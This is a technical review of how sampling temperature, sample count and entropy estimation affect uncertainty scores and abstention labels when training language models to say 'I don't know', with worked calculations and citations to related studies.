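Researchers usually judge an uncertainty score by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (Ye, Aichberger and colleagues, 2026) explains that any transformation that keeps the scores in the same order leaves AUROC unchanged and affects only where the cutoff should go. If changing the temperature changed the scores without reordering them, the developer could correct for it by moving the cutoff, and R-Tuning-U's half rule would need no correction.

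Temperature can also change how questions rank by uncertainty. Suppose a model gives two answers to one question, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and four answers to another, with probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. At T = 1 their entropies are 0.67 and 0.94, so the second question looks more uncertain. At T = 0.5 the entropies are 0.62 and 0.28, and the order reverses. A developer who uses entropy to refuse only one of them will therefore pick a different one at each temperature, whatever the cutoff. Agreement with the most likely answer ranks these two questions the same way at both temperatures, rising from 0.6 to 0.69 for the first and from 0.7 to 0.94 for the second. But temperature can change the ranking by agreement for other questions. At T = 2, the 0.99 question with the thousand irrelevant tokens has an agreement of 0.24, below the 0.52 of the question in the table.

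No single factor converts a cutoff from one temperature to another. In these examples, going from T = 1 to T = 0.5 lowers the split question's entropy by 8% and the other's by 70%. The developer has to find the new cutoff by sampling answers to pilot questions at the new temperature. If the old cutoff led to refusals on 35% of them, the simplest choice is the value that again gives 35%.

The match may be inexact, because ten answers can divide into groups in only 42 ways and many questions will have the same score. At a low temperature, so many questions may get unanimous answers that no cutoff gives a 35% refusal rate. If the pilot questions have reference answers, it is better to match the error rate among the questions labeled "answer", since the refusal rate can stay the same while the choice of which questions to refuse gets worse.

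### How success on a question varies with temperature

The most detailed measurements of single questions come from Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* They tested four models, the largest with 20 billion parameters, on programming problems, mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions about what characters in a story believe. They used 16 to 38 temperatures between 0.075 and 4.2, depending on the model and the question set. At each temperature, the model usually attempted each question 1,500 times, and they recorded how often it succeeded.

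They found two typical curves for success rate against temperature. If the greedy answer is correct, the success rate starts at 1 when T = 0 and falls as the temperature rises. If the greedy answer is wrong, it starts at 0, rises to a peak at some positive temperature and then falls. For many easy questions in the second group, the peak is very close to zero, because a little randomness is enough to change the wrong greedy answer.

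Part of this pattern follows from the definition of temperature. At T = 0 a model is deterministic, so it gets a given question either always right or always wrong, and at very high temperatures it produces near-random text. The claim that there is only one peak in between is empirical, and the smoothed curves can't confirm it because the fitting procedure allows only one. Orly and colleagues say that very few questions departed from the pattern, but they left out questions that the model never solved at any temperature, and they analyzed only the story questions with a success rate below 0.30 at the best temperature.

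For trivia, sampled accuracy at T = 0 is 1 if the greedy answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Raising the temperature from zero therefore lowers sampled accuracy on some questions and raises it on others, which can reorder them. If the standard response is the greedy answer, agreement share starts at 1 for every question, including those the model gets wrong, so it carries no information near T = 0.

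The temperatures at which the curves peak probably don't carry over to short factual questions. Programs and worked solutions are long, and one bad token can ruin them. If a higher temperature causes a ruinous error on 0.5% of tokens, a 300-token solution has a 22% chance of avoiding one, while a five-token answer has a 98% chance. Short factual answers should therefore tolerate higher temperatures. A model can also reach a correct proof by a less likely route, whereas a model that never learned where Le Bas died can only guess, so any extra success at a higher temperature is luck. Trivia datasets contain many questions whose answers the model never learned, and these are the ones a developer most wants to label "abstain".

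Some labeling rules count a question as known if at least one sample is correct. Orly and colleagues study this criterion under the name pass@K, where K is the number of attempts. They show that temperature matters most for questions that take about K attempts to solve. For a labeler, these are questions with a success rate near 10% when n = 10, or 18% when n = 5. Within the usual range of temperatures, much easier questions nearly always count as known and much harder ones nearly always count as unknown.

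*The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2024) found no statistically significant change in accuracy on multiple-choice questions between T = 0 and T = 1. As with prompts, though, many labels can change even when average accuracy stays the same.

### Which temperatures separate right answers from wrong ones

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, who introduced semantic entropy in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), obtained their highest AUROC at T = 0.5. They explained that raising the temperature makes the sampled answers more diverse but less accurate, and that 0.5 was a compromise between the two. Most later results favor a higher value. *Generating with Confidence* (2023) lowered T to 0.5 from defaults that were mostly 1.0 and reported that uncertainty became harder to estimate from the samples.

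Ye and colleagues tested a wider range of temperatures on function calling, in which a model writes a command for another program to run. They drew ten samples from each of eight models and computed semantic entropy after grouping equivalent commands. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 reduced mean AUROC by 0.01 to 0.09 on all ten test sets. Raising it from 1 to 1.5 increased mean AUROC by 0.03 or 0.04 on the eight sets in which every request had a solution. At T = 2 and T = 3, most of the gain disappeared, and some sets did worse than at T = 1.

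On the two sets that included requests no available function could fulfill, T = 1.5 brought almost no improvement (0 and 0.01). This matters for abstention because a question the model can't answer resembles those requests more than it resembles a solvable one. The gains on the other sets are also modest. For a single model, the standard error of AUROC was between about 0.03 and 0.07. Several of the ten sets also combine the same requests, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent sets would be.

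The best temperatures are similar for questions about images. In *UMPIRE*, Lau, Dao and colleagues (2026) varied T from 0.25 to 2 on 3,000 such questions, and most of the existing uncertainty scores they tested did best near T = 1. *Visual Semantic Entropy* (2026) reports the best results between 0.8 and 1.0 for two models on a different set. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), which uses repeated samples to estimate how likely a post is to deserve a label, reports an optimum between 0.7 and 1.0.

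In *Inv-Entropy* (2025), the AUROC of semantic entropy rose with temperature, from 0.55 at T = 0.3 to 0.68 at 0.7, 0.70 at 1.0 and 0.77 at 1.4. Each figure is uncertain by 0.04 or 0.05, so the rise between T = 0.3 and T = 0.7 is convincing, but the rise between T = 1.0 and T = 1.4 is less so. A score based on asking the model whether its answer is true stayed between 0.52 and 0.57 throughout. This fits the explanation that low temperatures hurt semantic entropy by removing the disagreement it measures.

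There is less evidence on trivia questions. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) makes the most direct comparison, using TriviaQA, Natural Questions and the reading-comprehension set SQuAD. Optimizing the temperature, instead of using either of the usual fixed values (0.5 and 1.0), raised AUROC and produced confidence scores that better matched the model's accuracy. This is a reason to test several temperatures, but it doesn't support any particular one.

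The best value also varies between models and datasets. *Monte Carlo Temperature* (Cecere, Bacciu and colleagues, 2025) shows this with four models and four question sets. For semantic entropy on TriviaQA, Falcon-40B did best at 0.6 and the smaller Falcon-7B-Instruct at 1.0. On SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, the best value for Falcon-40B was 0.3. A developer who copies a temperature from a paper on another model may therefore get somewhat less accurate labels, though about 0.7 to 1.0 seems a reasonable starting range.

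The sampling temperature should match the deployment temperature if the label is meant to estimate how often the deployed model will be right. If the label is meant to show whether the model knows the answer, the temperature is a measurement setting and need not match. Lau and colleagues make this point about their own score, and suggest that a developer can sample at a higher temperature to assess uncertainty and produce the final answer at a low one. Ye and colleagues and Cecere and colleagues likewise judge a separate answer drawn at T = 0 or T = 0.1. Because that answer is drawn separately, a higher sampling temperature can't make it worse, which weakens one side of the compromise that Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar described.

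### Sampling at several temperatures

A developer can draw each answer at a different temperature instead of searching for the best one. Cecere and colleagues took one answer at each of five evenly spaced temperatures from 0.1 to 1.0. They compared this mixture with the best fixed temperature for each model and dataset, which they identified using the test questions. The mixture fell short of the best fixed temperature by 3.77% on average, compared with 5.34% for a single temperature chosen for its performance on other models and datasets and 5.85% for a random one.

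These averages cover several uncertainty scores. For semantic entropy computed from counts, the method Tjandra and colleagues use, the average shortfalls based on the paper's AUROC figures are 2.3%, 4.5% and 6.0%. On TriviaQA and Natural Questions alone, the mixture is 2.3% behind and the borrowed temperature is 3.6% behind, a difference of about 0.01 in AUROC. The mixture isn't always better. With Mistral-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, semantic entropy weighted by probability reached an AUROC of 0.754 under the mixture and 0.824 at the best fixed temperature.

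Cecere and colleagues describe the mixture as statistically equivalent to the best fixed temperature because the differences were within 95% confidence limits. In a test of 1,000 questions, however, a shortfall of several hundredths can still be real. They also tested no temperatures above 1.0, where Ye and colleagues found their gains.

Orly and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion for pass@K. An ideal mixture of temperatures was about 10% better than each fixed temperature for at least some numbers of attempts, but most of the advantage disappeared once they tuned the single temperature to the number of attempts. A simplified case with two questions that have different best temperatures shows why. A sample succeeds with probability P_E at its question's best temperature and with probability P_C at a compromise temperature. For small probabilities, K attempts at the compromise temperature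 all fail with probability about exp(−K·P_C). If the attempts are instead split evenly between the two best temperatures, and each temperature works for only one question, all attempts at a question fail with probability about exp(−K·P_E/2). The split is better only if P_E is more than twice P_C, and the useful temperature ranges of most questions overlap too much for that.

Wide coverage is less useful for labeling than for finding solutions. *Grammars of Formal Uncertainty* (2025), which samples formal programs, argues for a separate temperature for each sample because repeated draws at one temperature produce too many similar outputs and leave gaps in coverage. But a labeler needs those repetitions, because the agreement share measures their frequency.

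A mixture that extends down to T = 0.1 also wastes a sample. An answer drawn at that temperature nearly always matches a standard response drawn at the same temperature, so with five samples the agreement share rarely falls below 0.2, however little the model knows. For the question in the table, the five temperatures give an average agreement of 0.87 and a pooled-answer entropy of 0.47, compared with 0.70 and 0.80 at T = 1. A developer who switches to a mixture no longer needs to tune the temperature but still needs to tune the entropy cutoff. Keeping the old cutoff of 0.5 would change this question's label from "abstain" to "answer".

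### Log-probabilities at a different temperature

Versions of semantic entropy that weight clusters by probability need log-probabilities from the inference engine, the software that runs the model. Common engines return them at T = 1 regardless of the sampling temperature, though some have a setting to change this. A developer can check by requesting the first token's log-probabilities for the same prompt at two temperatures. If the values are identical, the engine isn't applying the sampling temperature to them.

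Suppose ten samples at T = 0.5 give Paris nine times and Lyon once. The entropy computed from these counts is 0.33. Weighting the two answers by their probabilities at T = 0.5, rescaled to add up to 1, gives 0.27. Doing the same with their T = 1 probabilities, 0.7 and 0.2, gives 0.53, which changes the label if the cutoff is 0.5. This happens because the samples and the weights come from different distributions. The developer can't correct the weights using only the log-probabilities of the chosen tokens, since the denominator of the temperature formula covers the entire vocabulary at every step. Sampling at T = 1 or using counts avoids the mismatch.

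Repeated answers cause a related error even at T = 1. Suppose seven samples are Paris, two are Lyon and one is Rome, and the code sums the probabilities of all ten samples by answer. The totals are 7 × 0.7, 2 × 0.2 and 1 × 0.1, which rescale to 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. These are the probabilities at T = 0.5, and the entropy is 0.35 instead of 0.80. The code should count the probability of each distinct answer only once.

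Ye and colleagues' published formula sums over all the samples. If their code does the same with T = 1 log-probabilities, the temperatures in their experiment were effectively lower than labeled. For one-token answers, T = 1.5 would act like T = 0.6, and T = 1 like T = 0.5. Their best temperature may therefore be too high for a score based on counts. But at T = 1, the weighted and count-based scores had nearly the same AUROC, so the effect on their rankings may be small.

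### Picking a temperature on a pilot set

The evidence supports starting at T = 1.0 and checking a few alternatives on the developer's own model and questions. Checking four temperatures on 500 pilot questions, with ten samples per question at each temperature, takes 20,000 short answers. That is about 2% of the 876,220 answers Cheng and colleagues needed for ten samples per TriviaQA training question.

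1. Choose the pilot questions at random from the dataset, obtain reference answers for them and split them into two halves. Draw one standard response to each question at zero or very low temperature and judge whether it is correct. Keep these responses fixed for all the comparisons.
2. Sample answers at T = 0.5, 0.7, 1.0 and 1.5, with the labeling prompt, top-p setting and sample count planned for the full dataset. The sample count matters because a low temperature hides more differences when there are few samples.
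3. Read some of the disagreements at each temperature. If they consist largely of broken words or replies to a different question, the temperature is too high. If most questions are unanimous even though many standard responses are wrong, it is probably too low.
4. On the first half, compute the score's AUROC at each temperature, and estimate the uncertainty of the differences by resampling the questions, using the same resampled questions for every temperature.
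5. Keep T = 1.0 unless another value is clearly better. Then set the cutoff on the first half at the chosen temperature, and use the second half to check the ranking and the error rate among questions labeled "answer".

A small pilot can't reliably rank temperatures whose AUROCs are close. With an AUROC of 0.75 and equal numbers of right and wrong standard responses, the standard error is about 0.02 for 500 questions and 0.03 for the 250 in one half. Using the same questions for every temperature makes the comparison more precise than these figures imply, but a difference of 0.01 would still mean little. The held-out half is necessary because the highest of four noisy estimates tends to be too high.

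AUROC also gives weight to parts of the ranking that will never affect a label. Ye and colleagues found that one modification of another uncertainty score barely affected AUROC but improved the ranking among the most uncertain outputs. A developer who expects the model to refuse about 30% of questions should therefore also compare error rates among the remaining 70% and, if the AUROC values are close, prefer the temperature with the lower error rate. Neither a higher AUROC nor a lower error rate guarantees better refusals after training.

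Without reference answers, the developer can still carry out the third step but can't tell which temperature ranks the questions best. T = 1.0 is then the safer default for scores based on counts, with a fixed refusal fraction instead of a cutoff taken from another model. A mixture of temperatures is also reasonable if the developer leaves out the samples drawn at the lowest temperatures.

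## How many samples a reliable agreement estimate needs

For a given prompt and temperature, let the true share, p, be the probability that a sampled answer matches the standard response. The agreement share from n sampled answers estimates p. Most published pipelines draw ten answers. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026), an audit of hallucination detectors on small models, drew five, to reflect the amount of compute that a user with one consumer graphics card would tolerate. Ten answers are plenty for a question that the model almost always answers the same way, but far too few when p is near the cutoff.

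### The error in one agreement share

Each sampled answer either matches the standard response or doesn't. If the draws are independent, the number of matches follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p. A single match, scored 1 or 0, has variance p(1−p). The variances of independent draws add up to np(1−p), and dividing the count by n divides its variance by n². The standard error of the agreement share is therefore

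$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For the Le Bas question, with a true share of 0.6, the standard error is 0.155 at n = 10 and 0.077 at n = 40, so halving it takes four times as many samples.

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, turn the formula into a rule for choosing n. If the 95% confidence interval should extend no more than ε to either side of the estimate, then

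$$n \gtrsim \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

Estimating a share near 0.5 with 95% confidence takes 97 samples to get within 0.1 and 385 to get within 0.05. Yang and colleagues used 100 samples per question to measure what this report calls sampled accuracy. At that count, they report a standard error of about 0.0056 on a set of competition mathematics problems. That figure doesn't apply to a question near a cutoff of one half, where the standard error at 100 samples is still 0.05.

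They also warn that this kind of interval is unreliable when n is small or the share is close to 0 or 1. If ten out of ten answers match, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as though the model could never answer differently. The Wilson interval, which they mention as an alternative, is more sensible. It runs from 0.72 to 1 for ten matches out of ten, and from 0.31 to 0.83 for six out of ten, so in the second case the true share could be well below one half.

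All of this assumes independent draws. *Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs* (Nowak, 2025) points out that shared randomness and caching break this assumption. If every pair of samples has correlation ρ, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)ρ, so a correlation of 0.1 makes ten samples worth about five independent ones. Developers should make sure that the inference engine uses a fresh random seed for each draw and doesn't return stored answers.

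### From sampling error to wrong labels

Suppose that the rule is "answer if at least half of the samples agree with the standard response". With unlimited samples, a question with a true share of 0.6 would get the label "answer". Call any other label for it wrong. (This says nothing about whether Paris is the correct answer, only about whether the label reflects the model's actual behavior.)

If the true share of matching answers is 60%, a label based on five samples is wrong when two or fewer match. The probabilities of zero, one and two matches are 1.0%, 7.7% and 23.0%, which add up to about 32%. The probability that fewer than half match falls to 17% with 10 samples and 7% with 40. The next table repeats the calculation for other true shares.

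| True share | Right label | Wrong at n = 5 | Wrong at n = 10 | Wrong at n = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | answer | 0.9% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.7 | answer | 16% | 5% | 0.2% |
| 0.6 | answer | 32% | 17% | 7% |
| 0.55 | answer | 41% | 26% | 21% |
| 0.45 | abstain | 41% | 50% | 32% |
| 0.4 | abstain | 32% | 37% | 13% |
| 0.3 | abstain | 16% | 15% | 0.6% |
| 0.1 | abstain | 0.9% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |

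At a true share of 0.4, ten samples do worse than five because a tie counts as "at least half". An even n therefore pushes borderline questions towards "answer", which reduces errors on questions just above the cutoff and increases them on questions just below it. Averaged over true shares of 0.6 and 0.4, the error at n = 10 is 26.7%, exactly the error nine samples give at either share. Using an odd number of samples avoids favoring one label through ties.

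The table also shows how quickly the errors disappear away from the cutoff. Leaving ties aside, the number of samples that brings the chance of a wrong label down to 5% is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{1.645^2\,p(1-p)}{(p-c)^2}$$

where c is the cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.5, that means 14 samples for a true share of 0.7, 65 for 0.6 and about 270 for 0.55. Each halving of the distance to the cutoff roughly quadruples the cost, and a question that sits exactly on the cutoff has no stable label at any n. The uneven need is the reason for stopping early on easy questions.

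### Wrong labels across a dataset

The proportion of wrong labels in a dataset depends on how many of its questions lie near the cutoff. If the true shares are spread evenly from 0 to 1, all eleven possible match counts at n = 10 are equally likely. After five matches, the true share is as likely to be below 0.5 as above it, so half of those labels are wrong. The error rate falls to 27% after four or six matches, 11% after three or seven, 3% after two or eight, and less than 1% after the remaining counts. Overall, 12% of the labels are wrong.

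For any even n, the average works out as

$$\frac{1}{2}\binom{n}{n/2}2^{-n} \approx \frac{0.4}{\sqrt{n}}$$

This gives 6% at n = 40 and 4% at n = 100. At n = 10, about 90% of the wrong labels belong to questions with true shares between 0.3 and 0.7. More than 60% belong to questions with true shares between 0.4 and 0.6, which make up a fifth of all questions. Ties make wrong "answer" labels about twice as common as wrong "abstain" labels.

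Real datasets probably have fewer wrong labels than this, because their shares tend to cluster near 0 and 1, leaving few questions in the middle. Facts the model has learned well come up in nearly every sample, so many questions have shares near 1. When its answers are scattered among dozens of cities, any particular standard response may rarely come up again, so other questions have shares near 0. In a simple version of this U-shaped distribution, half of the questions have a true share of exactly 0 or 1 and the other half are spread evenly between them. Only the second half can get wrong labels, so the rate at n = 10 drops from 12% to 6%.

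*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) gives an idea of how strong the pile-up can be. It analyzed 265,000 answers, with 50 samples per question, to graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and competition mathematics. For the most consistent model, about 80% or more of the samples agreed on the majority answer in 77% of the GPQA entries. Ten samples would almost always be enough to label those questions under the half rule. But the majority answer was wrong in 48% of them, so the labels would be stable and would often train the model to give a false answer. (GPQA is multiple-choice, so agreement there may be higher than on open questions.)

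A developer can leave borderline questions out of the training set instead of drawing more samples. With evenly spread shares and n = 10, dropping every question with four, five or six matches removes 27% of the questions and lowers the proportion of wrong labels among the rest from 12% to 3.8%. Reaching about the same rate while keeping every question would take 100 samples per question. However, dropping borderline questions leaves few examples of moderate uncertainty in the training set. Zhu and colleagues do something similar by keeping only the most and least consistent questions.

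### Rules that require every answer to match

As the earlier example of a 95% success rate showed, a unanimity rule gets stricter as n grows. (With five samples, such a question would pass 77% of the time, against 60% with ten and 36% with twenty.)

If all n sampled answers must be correct, a question passes half the time when its true share of correct answers is 0.5 raised to the power 1/n. That share is 0.87 at n = 5, 0.93 at n = 10 and 0.97 at n = 20. Cheng and colleagues' default of ten correct answers out of ten therefore acts as a noisy cutoff at a true share of 0.93, although they write it as 1.0. Allowing one failure in 20 samples keeps about the same standard, since questions then pass half the time at a true share of 0.92.

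Under the opposite rule, which counts a question as known if at least one sample is right, a model needs a success rate of 13% to pass half the time with five samples, but only 7% with ten. Gekhman and colleagues drew 160 answers per question at T = 0.5. If those draws were independent, a success rate of 0.4% would be enough to pass half the time, so the rule could count a lucky guess as knowledge.

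Requiring unanimity also magnifies the entailment model's mistakes. Suppose the language model always answers "Paris" in some wording, and the entailment model wrongly rejects 3% of the matches. The chance that all ten answers pass is 0.97¹⁰, or 74%, so about a quarter of questions with perfectly consistent answers would fail. Under the half rule, the same error rate would almost never change the label.

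### Why the largest cluster looks too large

The agreement share is right on average because the developer picks the standard response before seeing the samples. The largest-cluster share is too high on average because the samples themselves determine which cluster is largest, and that cluster is usually as large as it is partly by chance.

Nowak works out the size of this bias for questions with two possible answers. It is greatest when both are equally likely, and for even n it then equals

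$$\frac{1}{2}\binom{n}{n/2}2^{-n}$$

which is 0.123 at n = 10. This accounts for the average share of 0.62 in the earlier example of random yes-or-no answers. (The expression is the same as the one for wrong labels under evenly spread shares.) The bias falls to 0.063 at n = 40. It is also smaller when one answer is clearly ahead: if Paris has probability 0.6 and Lyon 0.4, the average at n = 10 is 0.65. With more possible answers it can be worse. If ten cities are equally likely, the largest cluster in ten samples has an average share of about 0.27, when the true figure is 0.1.

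A fixed cutoff on largest-cluster share therefore becomes stricter as n grows. At a cutoff of 0.6, a model that answers yes or no at random passes 75% of the time with ten samples but only 27% of the time with 40. The agreement share has the same bias if the developer uses the most common sampled answer as the standard response and measures agreement with it on the same samples. Drawing the standard response separately, as Tjandra and colleagues do, avoids this bias.

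Another way to avoid the bias is to ignore the winner and compare the samples with one another. If nₖ is the number of answers in cluster k, the pairwise agreement is

$$A = \frac{\sum_k n_k(n_k-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Pairwise agreement is the fraction of sample pairs whose answers have the same meaning. Each pair matches with probability Σpₖ², where pₖ is the true probability of meaning k, so this fraction is an unbiased estimate of Σpₖ² for any sample count of at least 2. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) uses it to measure how often a model turns the same software requirement into equivalent logical formulas in five attempts. The paper notes that the formula for pairwise agreement is identical to the one for a single item in Fleiss's method for comparing several human raters.

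In the Le Bas example, with clusters of 6, 2, 1 and 1, the pairwise agreement is (30 + 2)/90 = 0.36. Summing the squares of the observed shares gives 0.42. This method overestimates agreement on average because it counts each answer as agreeing with itself. One minus Σpₖ² is the quadratic entropy, the probability that two sampled answers don't match. Lau and colleagues use it in their uncertainty score and state that its estimates typically vary less than those of the usual Shannon entropy when there are few samples.

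Pairwise agreement needs its own cutoff because it measures something different from the share of the leading answer. Five answers with probabilities of 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 have a pairwise agreement of 0.40, while an even split between two answers has 0.50. Pairwise agreement also barely distinguishes an even split from a split of 0.6 and 0.4, rising only from 0.50 to 0.52. At n = 10, even an unbiased estimate has a standard error of about 0.09 for the 0.6 and 0.4 split.

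Avoiding bias matters more when a developer averages over many questions, for example to compare the consistency of two models, because random errors cancel out but a bias in the same direction on every question doesn't. Nowak's rule for dividing a budget minimizes an upper bound on the error of the average consistency estimated from majority answers. It would split 20,000 calls into about 89 questions with 226 calls each, because the bias shrinks only with more calls per question. Pairwise agreement doesn't have this bias, so a few samples on each of several thousand questions would work better. Neither approach determines how many samples an individual label needs.

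### Labeling a pilot set twice

The developer can't count wrong labels directly, because that would require knowing the true shares, but can measure how often labels flip when the sampling is repeated. To do this, the developer takes a few hundred pilot questions, keeps their standard responses fixed, draws two fresh sets of n answers for each question, and counts how many labels differ between the sets.

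If q is the chance that a question gets the wrong label, the two labels differ when the first is wrong and the second right, or the other way round. The chance of a flip is

$$q(1-q) + (1-q)q = 2q(1-q)$$

At a true share of 0.6 and n = 10, the chance q of a wrong label is 0.166, so the label flips about 28% of the time. The flip rate for the pilot set estimates the average of 2q(1 − q). Since 2q(1 − q) can't exceed 2q, half the flip rate is a lower bound on the average chance of a wrong label. With evenly spread shares and n = 10, the expected flip rate is 16%, which gives a lower bound of 8%, and the actual share of wrong labels is 12%. A pilot of 500 questions would measure that flip rate with a standard error of 1.6 percentage points.

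Drawing 20 answers per question and splitting them at random into two groups of ten is convenient because the same answers can also be used to measure the flip rate at n = 5. But the check only detects random error. If both sets of labels depend on the same faulty entailment model or unsuitable prompt, they will contain the same mistakes. A cache that returns the first set of answers again will produce a flip rate of zero.

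Comparing the total number of refusals in the two passes is a poor substitute for comparing the labels question by question. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 questions, all with a true share of 0.6. At n = 10, each pass would label about 834 of them "answer", and the total would rarely differ from this by more than 25. But about 277 questions would get different labels in the two passes.

*AgentAbstain* (2026) found the same pattern in AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of answering questions. It ran each of two models three times on 526 tasks and checked whether they acted when they should and abstained when they should. On the tasks that called for abstention, the outcome varied across the three runs for 16.2% of tasks with GPT-5.5 and 37.3% with Kimi K2.5, though the overall scores varied by only 2.5 and 3.3 percentage points. If q is the chance of a given outcome, three independent runs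 disagree with probability 3q(1 − q) and two with probability 2q(1 − q), so these figures correspond to flip rates of about 11% and 25% between two runs. Each outcome came from a single attempt, so labels based on ten samples should flip less. Kimi K2.5's outcomes varied even though it ran at T = 0.

### Why detection quality levels off first

Studies that vary the number of samples usually measure how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones, and by that standard extra samples soon stop helping. Ye and colleagues computed semantic entropy in function-calling tests with between 5 and 40 samples at T = 1. Compared with ten samples, five lowered the mean AUROC by 0.02 to 0.05 on their ten test sets, 20 raised it by 0.01 or 0.02, and 30 raised it by 0.01 to 0.03. Using 40 samples brought no further gain.

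The result probably also applies to agreement, since the largest-cluster share had an AUROC at most 0.01 below that of count-based entropy on every test set in the same study. Whether it applies equally to trivia is less certain, because function calls vary less than free answers. Ye and colleagues found an average of 3.4 clusters per function-call request, compared with 6.4 on Natural Questions.

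*Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection* (2025) tested two detectors on an open version of Natural Questions, and both improved with more samples until about 11. For long answers, *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) found that going beyond five samples typically added less than 0.01. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) tried six sample counts from 3 to 20 and found that more samples did not consistently improve results across datasets and methods. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* compared the accuracy of reasoning chains whose entropy fell steadily with that of the rest. The gap changed by less than 1.5 percentage points when the entropy at each step came from 3, 5 or 10 answers.

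It would be a mistake to conclude from this that five or ten samples give reliable labels. A simple model makes the difference clear. Suppose that true shares are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that a standard response with true share p is correct with probability p. Ranking questions by their agreement share then gives

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{5}{6} - \frac{1}{3(n+1)}$$

The table compares this with the errors in the labels under the half rule.

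| n | AUROC | Wrong labels | Label flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.778 | 16% | 22% |
| 10 | 0.803 | 12% | 16% |
| 20 | 0.817 | 9% | 12% |
| 40 | 0.825 | 6% | 9% |
| 100 | 0.830 | 4% | 6% |

Increasing the number of samples from 10 to 30 adds 0.020 to the AUROC, and increasing it from 30 to 40 adds 0.003, which is close to what Ye and colleagues measured. From 10 to 40 samples, the AUROC rises by less than 3%, while the proportion of wrong labels halves. Even with 40 samples, about one label in eleven would change if the developer repeated the labeling.

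The two measures behave differently because AUROC compares right answers with wrong ones, and most such pairs have true shares that are far apart. Sampling noise seldom makes a question with a true share of 0.3 look more certain than one at 0.9. It often reverses the order of questions at 0.48 and 0.52, but this barely affects AUROC because, in this model, their standard responses are almost equally likely to be right. A cutoff at 0.5, however, gives those two questions opposite training targets. More sampling can't raise AUROC above 0.833, its value when every true share is known exactly, because the model repeats some wrong answers and is sometimes right when it is unsure.

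Wrong labels close to the cutoff do the least damage to accuracy. If a standard response is right 52% of the time, replacing it with "I don't know" gives up a right answer about as often as it prevents a wrong one. Ten samples are therefore acceptable if the developer mainly wants to mark the less reliable questions for refusal in the training set. Comparing two temperatures or two prompts by their labels requires more samples. At n = 10, resampling alone would change 16% of the labels in this model, so a smaller difference between two settings could not be distinguished from noise.

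### Reading probabilities instead of counting answers

For short answers, a developer with access to token probabilities can avoid much of the binomial noise. Sun and Zhang (2025), in *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, had a language model act as a consumer choosing whether to buy products at different prices. They recorded the probabilities of all the options at the token where the choice became clear, rather than only the option the model named. They prove that the average of these probabilities converges to the same value as the fraction of sampled choices if sampling is at T = 1 with the full vocabulary. In their study, the average reached sufficient accuracy with about a twentieth of the computation.

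The gain follows from the law of total variance. Let b be the probability of "Paris" at the deciding token, which can vary between runs because the model may write different words beforehand. A sampled match then has variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(b) + \mathrm{E}[b(1-b)]$$

Recording b itself leaves only the first term. If the labeling prompt makes the model begin with the answer, b is the same in every run, so the first term is zero and a single run gives the exact probability.

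The method is harder to apply to open questions, because Sun and Zhang start from a fixed list of options. A trivia answer can begin "Paris", "In Paris" or "The French capital", and the probability of the first token "Paris" leaves out the other two. The same first token can also begin different answers, such as Saint-Denis and Saint-Cloud. If the model reasons before it answers, it has usually settled on an answer before the deciding token. Then b is close to 0 or 1 in each run, the second term nearly vanishes, and reading the probabilities is hardly more precise than counting answers.

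## Estimating semantic entropy from few samples

The plug-in estimate of semantic entropy, which puts the observed cluster shares into the entropy formula, is too low on average whenever the model has more than one possible answer, and it gets lower with fewer samples. A developer who takes an entropy cutoff from a ten-sample pipeline and then draws five or twenty answers is therefore applying a different standard. Agreement shares don't have this bias, although a share from five answers is noisier than one from fifty.

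### Why the plug-in estimate is too low

If a model is equally likely to name any of ten cities, the true entropy is ln 10, or 2.30 nats. Ten samples include about 6.5 of the cities on average, and the missing cities add nothing to the sum. The plug-in estimate averages 1.77 nats.

Small samples underestimate entropy even when no answers are missing, because random fluctuations make a distribution look less even than it is, as Grassberger (2008) explains in *Entropy Estimates from Insufficient Samplings*. If three sampled answers are Lyon and one is Rome, the formula treats Lyon as three times as likely, although the difference may be luck. In *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions*, Arora, Meister and Cotterell (2022) use the concavity of entropy to prove that the estimate is too low on average. The observed shares match the true probabilities on average, but the average entropy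 of the samples is lower than the entropy of the true distribution.

They also derive the size of the error to first order:

$$\text{bias} \approx -\frac{K-1}{2n}$$

where K is the number of meanings the model could produce. For the ten cities this gives −0.45, somewhat less than the actual −0.53, because the approximation is accurate only when n is large compared with K. The next table gives the exact or nearly exact average of the plug-in estimate for three questions. In the second, the model answers Paris, Lyon, Rome and Marseille with true probabilities of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1.

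| Possible answers | True entropy | n = 5 | n = 10 | n = 20 | n = 40 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two, equally likely | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Paris 0.6, three others | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 1.01 | 1.05 | 1.07 |
| Ten, equally likely | 2.30 | 1.35 | 1.77 | 2.06 | 2.18 | 2.26 |

The bias is largest for the questions with the most possible answers, so it narrows the gaps between the scores. In this table, at least, the three questions stay in the correct order at every n.

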